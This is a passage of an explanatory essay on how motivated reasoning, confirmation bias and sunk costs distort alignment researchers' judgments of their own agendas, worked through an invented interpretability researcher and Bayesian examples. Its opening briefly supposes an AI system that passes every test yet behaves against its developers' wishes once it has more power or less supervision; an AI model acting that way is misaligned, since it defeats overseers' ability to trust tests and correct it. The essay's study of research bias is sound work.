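# Motivated reasoning and sunk costs when alignment researchers judge their own agendas

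## What researchers judge when they judge their own agenda

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on the training tasks, rather than by writing its behaviour rule by rule. So although they can inspect both the outputs and the numbers, they cannot reliably work out from either how the system will behave in a situation that training and testing did not cover. A system could pass every test and still behave in ways its developers never wanted once it has more power or less supervision. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent this, or to notice it in time.

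The same researchers also judge whether their work is likely to help. They do so when they choose projects, apply for grants and advise students, and their opinions carry weight because few outsiders understand the work well enough to second-guess them. But they have reasons to want a favourable answer if they have spent years on the research, enjoy it and have friends who do it too.

An *alignment agenda* is a sustained line of research meant to make AI systems do what people intend. One example is interpretability, the study of a model's internals. Interpretability researchers use tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that splits the model's internal activity into many features. They hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a city or a flattering tone.

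A research agenda depends on a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which the research should reduce risk from AI. For interpretability, the steps might be: (1) researchers find features that people can understand; (2) those features capture most of what matters in the model's computation; (3) the method keeps working on far more capable models; (4) auditors use it to discover that a model is deceiving its users; and (5) the developer holds the model back in response. A researcher's statement of how much the agenda helps, or how likely it is to help, is an *impact claim*, and it depends on every step. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. A slightly more generous estimate of 90% for each step nearly doubles the result, to 59%.

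### Correctness, technical success and risk reduction

A good opinion of an agenda can rest on three different judgments, and researchers and their audiences slide easily from one to another.

The judgment of correctness is about a particular result. Suppose an interpretability researcher claims that a certain feature represents flattery. Colleagues can rerun her code, read the texts that activate the feature, or artificially increase its activation and check whether the model's answers become more flattering. They may still argue about how to describe the feature, but they can get evidence within days or weeks and have a fair chance of exposing a wrong claim.

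Technical success means that the agenda reaches its goal, such as building tools that reliably show when a highly capable model is deceiving people. To judge whether it will, researchers have to rely on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real safety goal. A tool may find a deceptive habit that researchers planted in a small model, but it may take years to learn whether the tool would find one that arose unplanned in a much more capable model.

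Researchers also judge whether success would make the world safer. That depends largely on events outside the laboratory. Developers would have to use the resulting tools, trust them and be willing to delay a product. The tools would add little if other safety methods would have caught the same problems anyway. A better understanding of models might even help developers build more powerful ones sooner, or give them false confidence in a model that has passed inspection.

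Researchers get by far the least feedback on whether their agenda reduces risk. If a catastrophe does not happen, nobody can observe whether it would have happened without the agenda's tools. If one does happen, the correction comes too late to help. Yet this judgment matters most to someone deciding where to spend a career or a grant. An agenda can produce careful papers that other groups replicate and still be a poor way to reduce risk.

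### A researcher four years in

Marta, an invented researcher, left physics four years ago to join an interpretability group. She wrote much of the group's software for sparse autoencoders, has published on it and now supervises two students. This spring a visiting colleague compared two ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A simple statistical classifier trained directly on that activity did better than Marta's features. Nobody has found an error in her papers, but the comparison counts against sparse autoencoders as a route to safety tools, and Marta has to decide how much.

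*Motivated reasoning* is the mostly unconscious tendency to reach conclusions one wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two goals that people bring to a question. An accuracy goal is the wish to get the right answer, whatever it is, and a directional goal is the wish to arrive at a particular answer. People with a directional goal search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, but they accept it only if they can assemble a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They feel objective because they do not notice that their search was selective. Marta would look for faults in the comparison, and she might find that her colleague used an old version of her software and chose an unusually easy task. Both objections may be fair, but she is biased because she would not have looked for faults if her features had won.

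If Kunda is right that people can believe only what they can justify, motive should have little influence on researchers' judgments of correctness, because a failed replication is hard to argue away, but a great deal of influence on their judgments of risk reduction, because a competent person can build a respectable case for almost any estimate.

Marta may have several motives. Researchers have proposed that threats to a person's self-image can trigger motivated reasoning, but so can plainer goals such as material gain, saving effort or enjoying what one is doing, according to Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. They leave open whether the plainer goals work by themselves or only when they affect a person's sense of who they are. Their example is a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy. The news may threaten a pleasure, or it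 may threaten the person's identity as a coffee drinker. An equally enjoyable project elsewhere would remove Marta's motive if she merely enjoys the work, but not if she thinks of herself as an interpretability researcher.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experimental literature, found it even in people testing hypotheses in which they had no personal stake. Marta could be tired of interpretability, half hoping for a reason to leave, and still show it. One form that Nickerson describes is to ask how well an observation fits the favoured hypothesis without asking how well it fits the alternative. The proper measure is the likelihood ratio,

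P(D | H) / P(D | not H),

the probability of an observation D if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. Let H be the hypothesis that sparse autoencoders will lead to tools that detect deception in advanced models, and let D be a new sparse autoencoder that yields thousands of readable features. Marta might put the probability of D given H at 0.9 and feel encouraged. But readable features might turn up almost as often if the approach were a dead end for detecting deception, say with a probability of 0.8. The ratio is then only 1.125, and a belief of 30% should rise to between 32 and 33%. If Marta never asks about the alternative, every new batch of readable features will feel like strong support.

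A *sunk cost* is time, money or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. Marta's four years are gone whether she stays or leaves, so they should not enter the decision. The skill and software she has from those years should still count, because they make her more productive here than she would be elsewhere, and a move would carry a *switching cost* in retraining and lost output. Staying may well be sensible, and researchers can use formal models to work out when it is.

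People do count the years they have spent, however, and past spending seems to affect their forecasts too. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline that could develop a new plane although a competitor already sold a better one. Students who read that the company had already spent most of the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, while those who read that it had spent nothing yet put it at 34. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate encouraged students to continue or resulted from their decision to continue. The gap is modest, but researchers make the same kind of estimate when they claim their agenda will have an impact.

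*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing. Sunk costs can lead to it, and so can pride or optimism. Arkes and Blumer summarise a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw in which business students who felt responsible for a decision that had turned out badly then invested more in the same option than students whose decision had turned out well. Marta would be escalating if she responded to the comparison by asking for a third student and a much larger computing budget. She might be right to ask, since larger sparse autoencoders may work better. But the request looks suspicious if she would also have made it after a good result, because then the comparison didn't influence her.

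*Identity-protective cognition* is judging evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a group. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) describes people who credit and dismiss evidence in patterns that match the beliefs predominant in their group. This is easily mistaken for confirmation bias, because both lead people to rate agreeable evidence highly. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) distinguishes the two by cause. In identity-protective cognition, loyalty to the group shapes both what people already believe and how they read new evidence. An experimenter can therefore test for it by changing what the evidence implies for the group, leaving the prior belief alone, and seeing whether the rating changes. For Marta, the test would be whether she would take the comparison more seriously from the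 founder of her own group than from a critic who has long called interpretability a dead end.

Kahan argues that such reasoning can be perfectly rational for an ordinary citizen, whose opinion on climate change has no meaningful effect on the climate but does affect relations with friends and neighbours. The analogy to Marta is limited because her opinion of her agenda decides what she and her students will do for years, which ought to strengthen her wish to be accurate. But most of the harm from a misjudged agenda would fall on other people, much later, while a loss of standing would affect her within the week.

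### Bias and overselling

Motivated reasoning differs from knowingly overselling. Suppose Marta privately gives her agenda a 15% chance of producing usable tools but tells a funder that success is likely. She has exaggerated on purpose, and she would still bet at 15%. Nickerson illustrates this kind of deliberate case-building with the attorney, whose job is to argue one side. He uses "confirmation bias" to mean selecting evidence without being aware of it.

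A funder who wants to deter overselling can compare past promises with results, or ask for candour and penalise researchers who aren't candid. But asking for candour won't change the estimate of a researcher who has sincerely talked herself into 40%, because she already believes it. Nickerson concedes that the line between deliberate and sincere exaggeration is less clear in real life. The experiments he reviews also suggest that once people have taken a position, their main purpose becomes defending it. A promise to a funder is such a position, so a researcher who knowingly exaggerates may come to believe what she promised.

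### When expert intuition deserves trust

Marta could reply that she knows the field, and that an experienced researcher's sense of what is promising deserves some trust. Sometimes it does. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that people do develop expertise in making decisions, but only under specifiable conditions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote the best-known statement of those conditions, though they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options.

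Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as recognition: the situation presents a cue, and the expert's memory supplies what the cue means. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough for cues to carry information. The expert needs long practice in it, and feedback must be quick and clear. (They group practice and feedback together as the opportunity to learn, which makes two conditions by their count.)

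Kahneman and Klein contrast regular environments such as firefighting, where a building probably gives early signs of collapse, with irregular ones such as share prices and long-term politics. Poker counts as regular even though its outcomes are uncertain, because better play reliably improves the odds. Marta's daily experiments are fairly regular. Her sense of technical success is less well founded, since each generation of models differs from the last and nobody has established which early signs predict eventual success. Risk reduction depends on what companies and governments do over many years, so judging it resembles the political forecasting that Philip Tetlock studied. Kahneman and Klein report that the highly educated experts in that research were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

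Marta has trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders, but she has followed only one agenda, and not to its end. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it because they have seen many sick infants. To develop similar skill at judging agendas, an alignment researcher would need to have watched dozens of them run from the first paper to their final effect on risk. No agenda has yet run that course, because the risks that most worry the field lie in the future.

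The three judgments differ most in the feedback Marta gets. She gets an answer from an experiment in hours or days, and colleagues respond to a paper within months. She gets no answer about whether her agenda reduces risk, and the signals she does get may mislead her. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, infecting them and making his predictions come true. A milder version of this can happen with a research agenda. If Marta's confidence attracts money, students and citations, her subfield's growth will look like evidence that she was right, although her confidence helped cause it.

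So Marta is probably an expert on correctness but, for now, far from one on risk reduction. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and consider it normal in most professions. But Marta cannot feel where her skill ends. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he stayed sure of his judgments even after statistics from the training school showed that they predicted almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein also describe how people replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked to guess the final grades of a student who read fluently at age four, most people name grades as impressive as the early reading. Similarly, when asked whether her agenda will reduce risk, Marta may instead report how good her results are.

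These conditions apply to intuition, and they still matter when alignment researchers write out their theories of change and argue over each step. Writing out the steps lets critics attack a particular one, but the probability a researcher assigns to each is still largely a hunch, and overestimates compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Motives can also influence deliberate reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan points to studies in which expert scientists sometimes skewed even careful evaluations of evidence towards the results they hoped for.

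When Kahneman and Klein's conditions are not met, a judgment is unreliable but not necessarily too favourable. Without feedback Marta could as easily be too gloomy, and a researcher who has just left an agenda has motives for finding it hopeless. A funder cannot solve this by asking an outsider, who lacks the same feedback and knows less about the work. Anyone who hears Marta put her agenda's chances at 30% therefore needs to know whether liking the work, having spent years on it and belonging to the group shift such a figure by a few points or double it. They also need to know which practices make the figure more accurate, rather than only making researchers feel that they have dealt with the problem.

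## When staying with an agenda is reasonable and when it is bias

A critic who calls Marta's estimate biased is comparing it with what a fair-minded researcher would believe in her place. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, supplies that benchmark. Her decision to stay or leave should instead be judged by comparing what she could achieve from now on under each option. Marta could meet one standard without meeting the other. She might judge her agenda fairly but stay because of loyalty to her four years of work, or she might overrate it and still be right to stay.

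### How far a bad result should move a belief

Suppose that before her colleague's comparison, Marta gave her agenda a 60% chance of producing usable safety tools. Suppose also that her features were four times as likely to lose such a comparison if the agenda was going to fail as if it was going to succeed. Her odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, were 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. By Bayes' rule, she should divide those odds by four after the loss, which gives 0.375, or a probability of 27%.

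Instead she finds the old software version and the easy task, and decides that the loss was only twice as likely if the agenda was failing. Her odds fall to 0.75, or 43%. She has moved 17 points in the right direction, so she feels she took the result seriously. An unbiased colleague who began at 75%, with odds of 3, divides by four and also arrives at 43%. A funder who hears only that figure cannot tell which of them was biased.

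The political scientist Andrew Little showed that the confusion can go deeper. He modelled people who want to be accurate but also want to reach particular conclusions. As Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proved, every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no motive and a different starting belief who would report identical beliefs after any evidence. The formula appears in a preliminary note, Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*. A person who trades accuracy against pleasantness will settle on

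p_i = q_i e^(v_i) / Σ_j q_j e^(v_j),

where q_i is the probability that the evidence supports for possibility i, and v_i is how much the person likes believing it. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If Marta is indifferent to the idea of failure (v = 0) and likes the idea of success with a strength of 0.69, then e^0.69 is about 2, and her odds of success are always twice what they should be. She says 75% when the evidence supports 60%, and 43% when it supports 27%. Bayes' rule also multiplies each possibility by a number and rescales, so liking a conclusion works like one extra piece of evidence for it. An observer cannot tell whether the doubling came from Marta's wishes or from something she learned years ago.

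Further negative results, each four times likelier if the agenda is failing, expose one kind of bias and leave the other hidden.

| Negative results so far | Unbiased, starts at 60% | Starts at 60%, reads each result as 2 to 1 | Liking doubles her odds | Unbiased, starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 27% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 4% | 4% |

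The bias of the researcher who discounts each result shows after the second one, when she says 27% and the colleague who began at 75% says 16%. If a researcher's liking instead doubles her odds at the start, her later estimates never reveal it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, argue that a motive that shifts only the starting belief is nearly impossible to detect with any research design. They consider it less harmful in the long run, because enough evidence will bring people with different motives to the same belief. Researchers can't count on this for beliefs about risk reduction, where hardly any evidence arrives.

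Motives may both create disagreement and weaken the influence of evidence. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters judging politicians. In the model, motivated reasoning leads voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs, and it reduces the influence of a politician's performance on what voters believe. A research field could tolerate the disagreement, but it would suffer more if results stopped influencing what researchers think.

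Little's result means that critics cannot prove a motive from Marta's 43%, but also that she cannot clear herself by pointing out that a 75% starting belief would make the figure rational. It also matters where that starting belief came from. The essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* imagines a person who learns that someone has just altered her starting beliefs at random with a brain probe. She would probably want to reverse the change. Marta can defend the 75% if she reached it by reading several independent assessments. She has reason to distrust it if she started there because her first job offer happened to come from an interpretability group, and she would have been equally keen on another group's work if that group had hired her.

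### What a record of estimates could reveal

If Marta wrote down her estimate after every important result, readers could look for the patterns in the table. But they would also need to know how strongly each result counts against the agenda. Little and Nunnari point out that without this knowledge, an observer can't tell whether someone revised a belief correctly, even if the observer knows what the person believed before and after. Marta's objections may be sound, and 2 to 1 may be the right reading.

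A researcher can make her record more useful by writing down in advance how she would interpret each outcome. If she writes that a loss would count 4 to 1 against her agenda and afterwards calls it 2 to 1, she needs to explain the change.

She should also record how she reads good news. Many people give too little weight to new information of any kind, which experimenters call conservatism. In Little's note, conservatism means raising the likelihood ratio to a power below one, such as one half when 4 is read as 2. If Marta also reads a favourable 4-to-1 result as 2 to 1, she is just slow to change her mind. If she discounts only the bad news, the cause is either motivated reasoning or plain confirmation bias.

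One-sided discounting should also show up in averages. Suppose the comparison had an 80% chance of going against Marta's features if the agenda was failing and a 20% chance if it was succeeding. If she starts out 60% confident that the agenda is succeeding, she should expect a loss 44% of the time and a win 56% of the time. A loss should lower her estimate to 27% and a win should raise it to 86%, and the weighted average of the two is 60%. An unbiased researcher should not expect a result, on average, to raise her estimate. If Marta falls only to 43% after a loss but still rises to 86% after a win, the average is 67%. Luck would hide this drift in one researcher's record, but a large group that pooled hundreds of forecasts might detect it, provided the starting estimates were about right.

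Little and Nunnari test for bias differently, by checking whether the order in which people learn things changes their conclusions. Order shouldn't affect an unbiased person's final belief once she has all the information, but someone who already knows which conclusion she wants may read the arguments selectively. Their study asked Americans about real ballot propositions. Some participants learned of a possible motive to favor one side before reading the arguments, and others learned of it afterward. Order made no detectable difference when the motive came from a party endorsement, but it did when participants had to argue for an assigned side. An alignment researcher writing a grant renewal is also arguing for a side. If the finding carries over from survey participants to scientists, which is uncertain, Marta would read the comparison more fairly before drafting her renewal than after.

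These tests assume that motives make a belief move too little. A different mechanism would leave a different record. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, supposes that the mind first works out the correct probability unconsciously and then accepts whichever hypothesis has the higher expected payoff, much as Pascal recommended belief in God as a good bet. The payoff from accepting hypothesis A is

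V(A) = Σ_H V(A, H) P(H | evidence),

the value of accepting A if H is true, weighted by the probability of H and added up over the possibilities. Say that believing in her agenda is worth 10 to Marta if it is succeeding and 4 if it is failing, since she would at least keep her friends and her hopes for a while. Giving up is worth 6 if the agenda is failing and nothing if it is succeeding. At a probability of 27%, believing is worth 5.6 and giving up 4.4, so she believes. One more negative result takes the probability to 9%, believing is then worth 4.5 and giving up 5.5, and she loses her faith all at once. Rigoli offers this as theory and does not try to settle how much motives matter in practice. Hutmacher and colleagues also list the problem of telling motivated reasoning from other causes of bias among the field's open questions.

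### When leaving pays

Suppose Marta produces 8 units of useful safety research a year in interpretability. She could produce 12 a year in another agenda, but would first spend half a year retraining and produce nothing in that time. (The half year is an invented figure, and researchers who have studied scientists changing fields can say more about how much output is really lost.) If she has T more years in which her work can matter, staying yields 8T units and switching yields 12(T − 0.5), or 12T − 6. The two are equal at 1.5 years. Staying yields more if she has one year left (8 units against 6), and switching yields more if she has three (30 against 24).

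T may be much shorter than a career. If Marta expects that within a year or so AI companies will make the decisions her research could influence, she has a good reason to stay with the weaker agenda.

Her four past years affect the sum only through her skill, which the 8 units a year already reflect. A newcomer or a colleague with ten years of experience would face the same choice if they also produced 8 units a year.

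However, this calculation can easily go wrong if an input is wrong. If Marta rates her present work at r units a year, she will think switching worthwhile only when she has more than 6/(12 − r) years left. That threshold is 1.5 years at the correct rating of 8, two years at 9, three years at 10 and six years at 11. If she rates her own work at 12, equal to the alternative, she will never switch, because she would lose half a year and gain nothing. In each case she would have reasoned correctly about sunk costs, so teaching her about them would not correct the error. Her past investment may still have affected the answer by raising r, as past investment seemed to raise the forecasts of Arkes and Blumer's students.

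### Whether past effort can be a reason to stay

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in 2010 that considering past costs can be rational, since past spending carries information, abandoning a project can harm a reputation, and money or time already spent leaves less for anything else.

Past work on an agenda can give evidence for staying or for leaving. If Marta's tool needs five known components and she has built four, her next year on it is worth far more than an average one. But four years without a usable tool may mean that the tool can't be built. If a project starts out equally likely to be feasible or impossible, and a feasible project has a 50% chance of succeeding in any given year, then four years without success lower the chance that it is feasible from 50% to about 6%. Someone influenced by the sunk cost effect would count the four years in favour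 of staying in both cases.

Marta can count future damage to her reputation against switching. If the lost trust set her back as much as the half year of retraining, the break-even point would rise from 1.5 years to three. She would lose that trust only because other people treat leaving as a sign of unreliability, so funders who want researchers to leave failing agendas can stop penalising them for it. A shortage of time or money can also justify staying. If Marta's remaining funding covers only fourteen months and she cannot raise more, she should stay, because the funding would run out before the break-even point.

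McAfee and the Mialons defend considering present facts that past investment has created. Two researchers who agree about those facts should make the same choice, even if one has worked on the agenda for one year and the other for ten.

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that what people do later can change the significance of what they did earlier, and that a person can reasonably care that past sacrifices, her own or other people's, were not in vain. On this view, Marta makes no mistake if she simply wants her four years to have led to something.

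But with three years left, Marta would produce 6 more units by switching. Staying redeems the four years only if the agenda succeeds, which has a 27% chance on a fair reading of the evidence. To justify staying, redemption would have to be worth at least 22 units to her, nearly three years of her current output. At her inflated estimate of 43%, it would have to be worth only 14, so overrating the agenda also makes staying look easier to justify than it is. Other people would bear most of the loss, and a funder has no obvious reason to pay for Marta's sense of a completed story. Kelly's argument may still justify staying when the gap between the agendas is small, but it cannot justify a higher estimate, because wanting the years redeemed is no evidence that they will be.

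### Overestimates without a motive

Even a researcher with nothing at stake would tend to overrate the agenda she picked. Suppose five agendas are each worth 10 units a year, and a newcomer's estimate of each is independently 7 or 13 with equal probability. Her estimates are right on average, but she joins the agenda that looks best. At least one of the five will look like a 13 in 31 cases out of 32, so the agenda she joins will look worth 12.8 on average. This tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best among noisy estimates is called the *optimizer's curse*, and it gets worse as the estimates get noisier or the options more numerous.

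The newcomer can correct for it by moving every estimate towards the average for agendas of that kind, and moving noisier estimates further. If true values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, her errors have a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a bell curve, she should keep only 2²/(2² + 4²), or a fifth, of each estimate's distance from the average. She should then rate an agenda that looks worth 16 at 11.2. Judgments of risk reduction probably have the largest errors, so they need the largest correction.

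The curse also gives Marta a reason to stay. She has had four years to discover interpretability's disappointments, while her estimate of 12 for the alternative is a first impression of whichever agenda looked best from outside. If the alternative is really worth 10, the break-even point rises from 1.5 years to 2.5. A researcher who hesitates to leave for a new and exciting agenda may be allowing for this, even if she couldn't explain it.

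Selection can produce a similar error across a whole group. Say an agenda has a 20% chance of success and 100 newcomers assess it honestly: 25 of them say 10%, 50 say 20% and 25 say 30%. If only the most hopeful 25 join, members will put the chance at 30% and everyone else will put it at about 17% on average. The members overestimate their agenda, but none of them has distorted any evidence. The gap will widen if members who lose faith leave and a later survey counts them as outsiders.

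A difference between insiders' and outsiders' estimates of an agenda does not by itself show motivated reasoning. Tracking how an overestimate changes over time would help to identify its cause. If a researcher overrates her agenda because of selection or the optimizer's curse, she does so from the day she joins, and her estimate should fall as results arrive. If the cause is attachment or past effort, the overestimate should grow over the years. To test this, researchers would have to record their estimates of an agenda before joining it. Funders can more easily allow for selection, by also asking people who considered the agenda and declined.

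### Stubbornness as a public good

A field may benefit from researchers who stick with an unlikely idea. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should divide themselves among rival methods. If everyone works on the method most likely to succeed, the last few researchers to join add little and might add more by trying something else.

In a hypothetical field of ten researchers, agenda A has a 50% chance of success if all ten work on it. If three of them work on agenda B instead, A has a 45% chance and B has a 20% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is then 1 − 0.55 × 0.80, or 56%, so the field does better with three people on the agenda less likely to succeed.

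Kitcher noticed that scientists who cared only about finding the truth might all choose A, while scientists who wanted credit might spread out. If the people on a successful agenda share the credit equally, each of the three on B can expect 20/3, or 6.7%, of the credit for a success. If one of them moved to A, she could expect at most 50/8, or 6.3%, so she has no reason to move. She can stay on B while giving it a 20% chance of success, without believing that it is the better bet.

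Belief plays a larger part in simulations that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010. His simulated scientists always use whichever of two methods they currently think is better, and they share their results. If everyone sees all the results, an unlucky early run can lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after a large study in the 1950s failed to find the bacteria. The theory turned out to be right. The simulated groups did better if they communicated less, or if their members started with extreme beliefs that took a lot of evidence to change. But groups with both features kept disagreeing indefinitely and failed to settle on the truth. Zollman concluded that a field needs temporary diversity.

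In Zollman's simulation, scientists work on a method only if they believe in it. Real researchers can have other reasons. For example, a funder can pay three people to pursue agenda B, and they can accept with an accurate view of its chances. So the argument supports working on B, but it supports overconfidence in B only if people cannot do the work without it. Perhaps some can't, because it is hard to spend years on something with a 20% chance of success, and a little self-deception may keep a person going.

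But researchers talk to each other. If the three people on B sincerely tell everyone that it has a 60% chance, the other seven may join them, and the field loses the diversity that was supposed to excuse the exaggeration. Exaggeration can also mislead the people whom alignment researchers advise. For example, a developer that believes a tool reliably detects deception may release a model it would otherwise have held back. And the diversity argument applies only to neglected agendas. If Marta works on the crowded one, her stubbornness keeps a capable researcher away from an alternative where she would be more useful.

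### How small biases could compound

In 2026 Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who earlier studied the brain basis of cognitive biases, proposed a rough model of how several biases combine. Bias can enter when people frame a question, select evidence, evaluate it and remember it. It can also enter at the same four stages in the people they trust, whose framings, selections, evaluations and memories they partly adopt. Each of these eight stages supplies the material for the next, so Herd treats each bias as a factor that inflates the odds of the favoured conclusion and multiplies the factors together.

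One column of Herd's table describes a caricature of an average scientist, who looks at all the evidence but is attached to her own framings. Bias multiplies her odds by 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for selection, 1.12 for evaluation and 1.1 for memory, or 1.69 altogether. The social stages have the same four factors, which brings the total to 1.69², or 2.87. Because the biases do not all push the same way, Herd keeps only 70% of the excess over 1, which gives 1 + 0.7 × 1.87, or 2.31. This factor would turn a fair belief of 50%, which has odds of 1, into just under 70% (Herd gives 69%), and a fair 10% into 20%.

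The result depends heavily on a few of the inputs.

| Change to the model | Factor after the 70% adjustment | A fair 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.31 | 70% |
| No framing bias, individual or social | 1.59 | 61% |
| No social stages | 1.49 | 60% |
| Social stages push the other way | 1.00 | 50% |

Herd found no usable measurements of framing bias and calls his figure a guess. He makes the social stages as large as the individual ones because he has no better estimate. Together, these two choices produce most of the effect. The last row describes someone who is attached to her agenda but whose most respected friends criticize it. Her biases and theirs cancel out, so the 70% applies only to researchers surrounded by people with the same hopes.

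Herd also converts ratings into changes of belief without much justification. In experiments, people commonly rate agreeable evidence about 12% more highly than disagreeable evidence, and he takes this to raise the odds by 12%. But a reviewer could rate an unwelcome paper's methods 12% lower and still update her beliefs as much as she should. She could also discount each of ten unwelcome results by 12%, and evaluation alone would then contribute a factor of 1.12¹⁰, or 3.1. Herd's model applies the same factor whether there is one result or fifty.

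Some stages may also overlap. When a participant in an experiment rates an argument, the counterarguments she remembers already influence her rating, so a separate factor for memory may count the same bias twice. Herd acknowledges a similar doubt about whether to count both memory and selection.

Herd describes his numbers as very rough and invites readers to replace them, standing only by the claim that biases compound in some form. That seems likely, since selective reading distorts the evidence a person later evaluates. But nobody could confirm the total from researchers' estimates. Little's result makes a constant factor on the odds undetectable, because a researcher whose odds are multiplied by Herd's 2.31 looks the same as an unbiased one who started out more hopeful. Experimenters have to measure the bias at each stage separately, while controlling the evidence.

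### What an accusation of bias establishes

A critic who proved that Marta was biased would have explained why she believes in her agenda. But whether the agenda will work depends on the models, the methods and what developers do with them, and her motives change none of these.

Marta's bias reduces what a listener can learn from her opinion. Suppose she would call her agenda promising 95% of the time if it was promising and 90% of the time if it wasn't. Her praise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, and should move a funder only from 30% to 31%, so the funder should more or less ignore it. Dropping to 20% would be a mistake, because her praise isn't evidence against the agenda. An admission of doubt should move the funder further, from 30% to about 18%, because she would call the agenda unpromising 10% of the time if it was unpromising and 5% of the time if it was promising.

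The funder can examine Marta's reasons without relying on her, just as colleagues can rerun an experiment whatever its author hoped to find. Her motives still matter when considering what she may have left out, such as a comparison she never ran or an unfavourable result she didn't write up. A critic who suspects bias can use that suspicion to decide where to look, but still has to find an actual flaw or omission.

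Critics have motives too. A researcher in a rival agenda competes with Marta for grants and students, and some people earn a reputation for rigour by predicting that other people's ideas will fail. Little and Nunnari observe that both sides in political disputes often end up equally sure that they are reading the evidence rationally and that their opponents are biased. In their experiment with assigned sides, participants who had to argue against a proposition were open to the same distortion as those who argued for it.

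Little's equivalence applies to critics too. A rival who puts Marta's agenda at 10% may be a fair-minded person with a low starting belief or a motivated person with a higher one, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. A funder who discounts Marta's 43% because of her four years but accepts the rival's 10% unadjusted has corrected for only one of the two possible biases. It would be fairer to ask both Marta and the rival what they thought of the agenda before they had a stake in it, and which result would change their minds.

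## Experiments on motivated reasoning and group identity

We can't tell from a researcher's estimate whether a motive influenced it, because a different prior belief could explain the same estimate. Experimenters address this by giving some people a reason to want a particular answer, giving others no reason or a reason to want the opposite answer, and showing everyone the same evidence. If people are assigned to these groups at random, their prior beliefs should balance out between the groups.

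In one of the experiments that Kunda reviews, students saw a man answer a set of history questions perfectly. Those who expected him to be their partner in a trivia game rated his knowledge of history more highly than those who expected him to be their opponent. But the future opponents still rated him above average, because they had seen his perfect score. They played down the score by deciding that the average student was also good at these questions and that luck played a large part. On Kunda's account, they could discount his knowledge only as far as they could justify doing so.

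People have more room to reach the conclusion they want when the question is vague. Most people rate themselves above average on most good qualities, and the psychologist David Dunning and his colleagues found that they do so more for ambiguous traits such as sensitivity, which people can define to suit themselves. When the experimenters supplied a definition, this tendency shrank. Even a numerical estimate leaves some room. Kunda describes students who gave the same percentage chance that people in their situation would have to take a test. On a scale without percentages, they rated their own chance differently depending on how much effort they expected to put into preparing.

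People also need some relevant information to reach the conclusion they want. In several experiments, volunteers who expected to date someone liked that person better than other people did. The effect disappeared in one group of men who knew only trivial things about the woman, such as her tastes in food and colours, apparently because they had no basis for a good impression.

Claims about a research agenda's impact leave room for motivated reasoning because they are vague and there is plenty of evidence to choose from. "Interpretability is promising" might mean that it produces good papers, attracts good students or will one day stop a dangerous release, and Marta can find support for the first two in any month's reading. She would have less room if asked to estimate the probability that, within five years, an auditor will use a sparse autoencoder to catch a deception that simpler tools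 missed.

### Easier standards for welcome claims

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Usually about a fifth of people get it right. Most choose E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

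Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave some people a reason to want a rule to be false. In their experiment, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire that clearly showed whether they were high or low in "emotional lability" (how strong and changeable their emotions were). The experimenter then described a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some students were told the rule that everyone with low lability had died early, and others were told the same rule about high lability. Each student saw four cards, reading low lability, high lability, early death and late death, and chose two to turn over to test the rule. Of the 24 students whose own type was supposed to die early, 11 chose correctly (46%). Of the 20 testing a rule about the other type, 2 did (10%).

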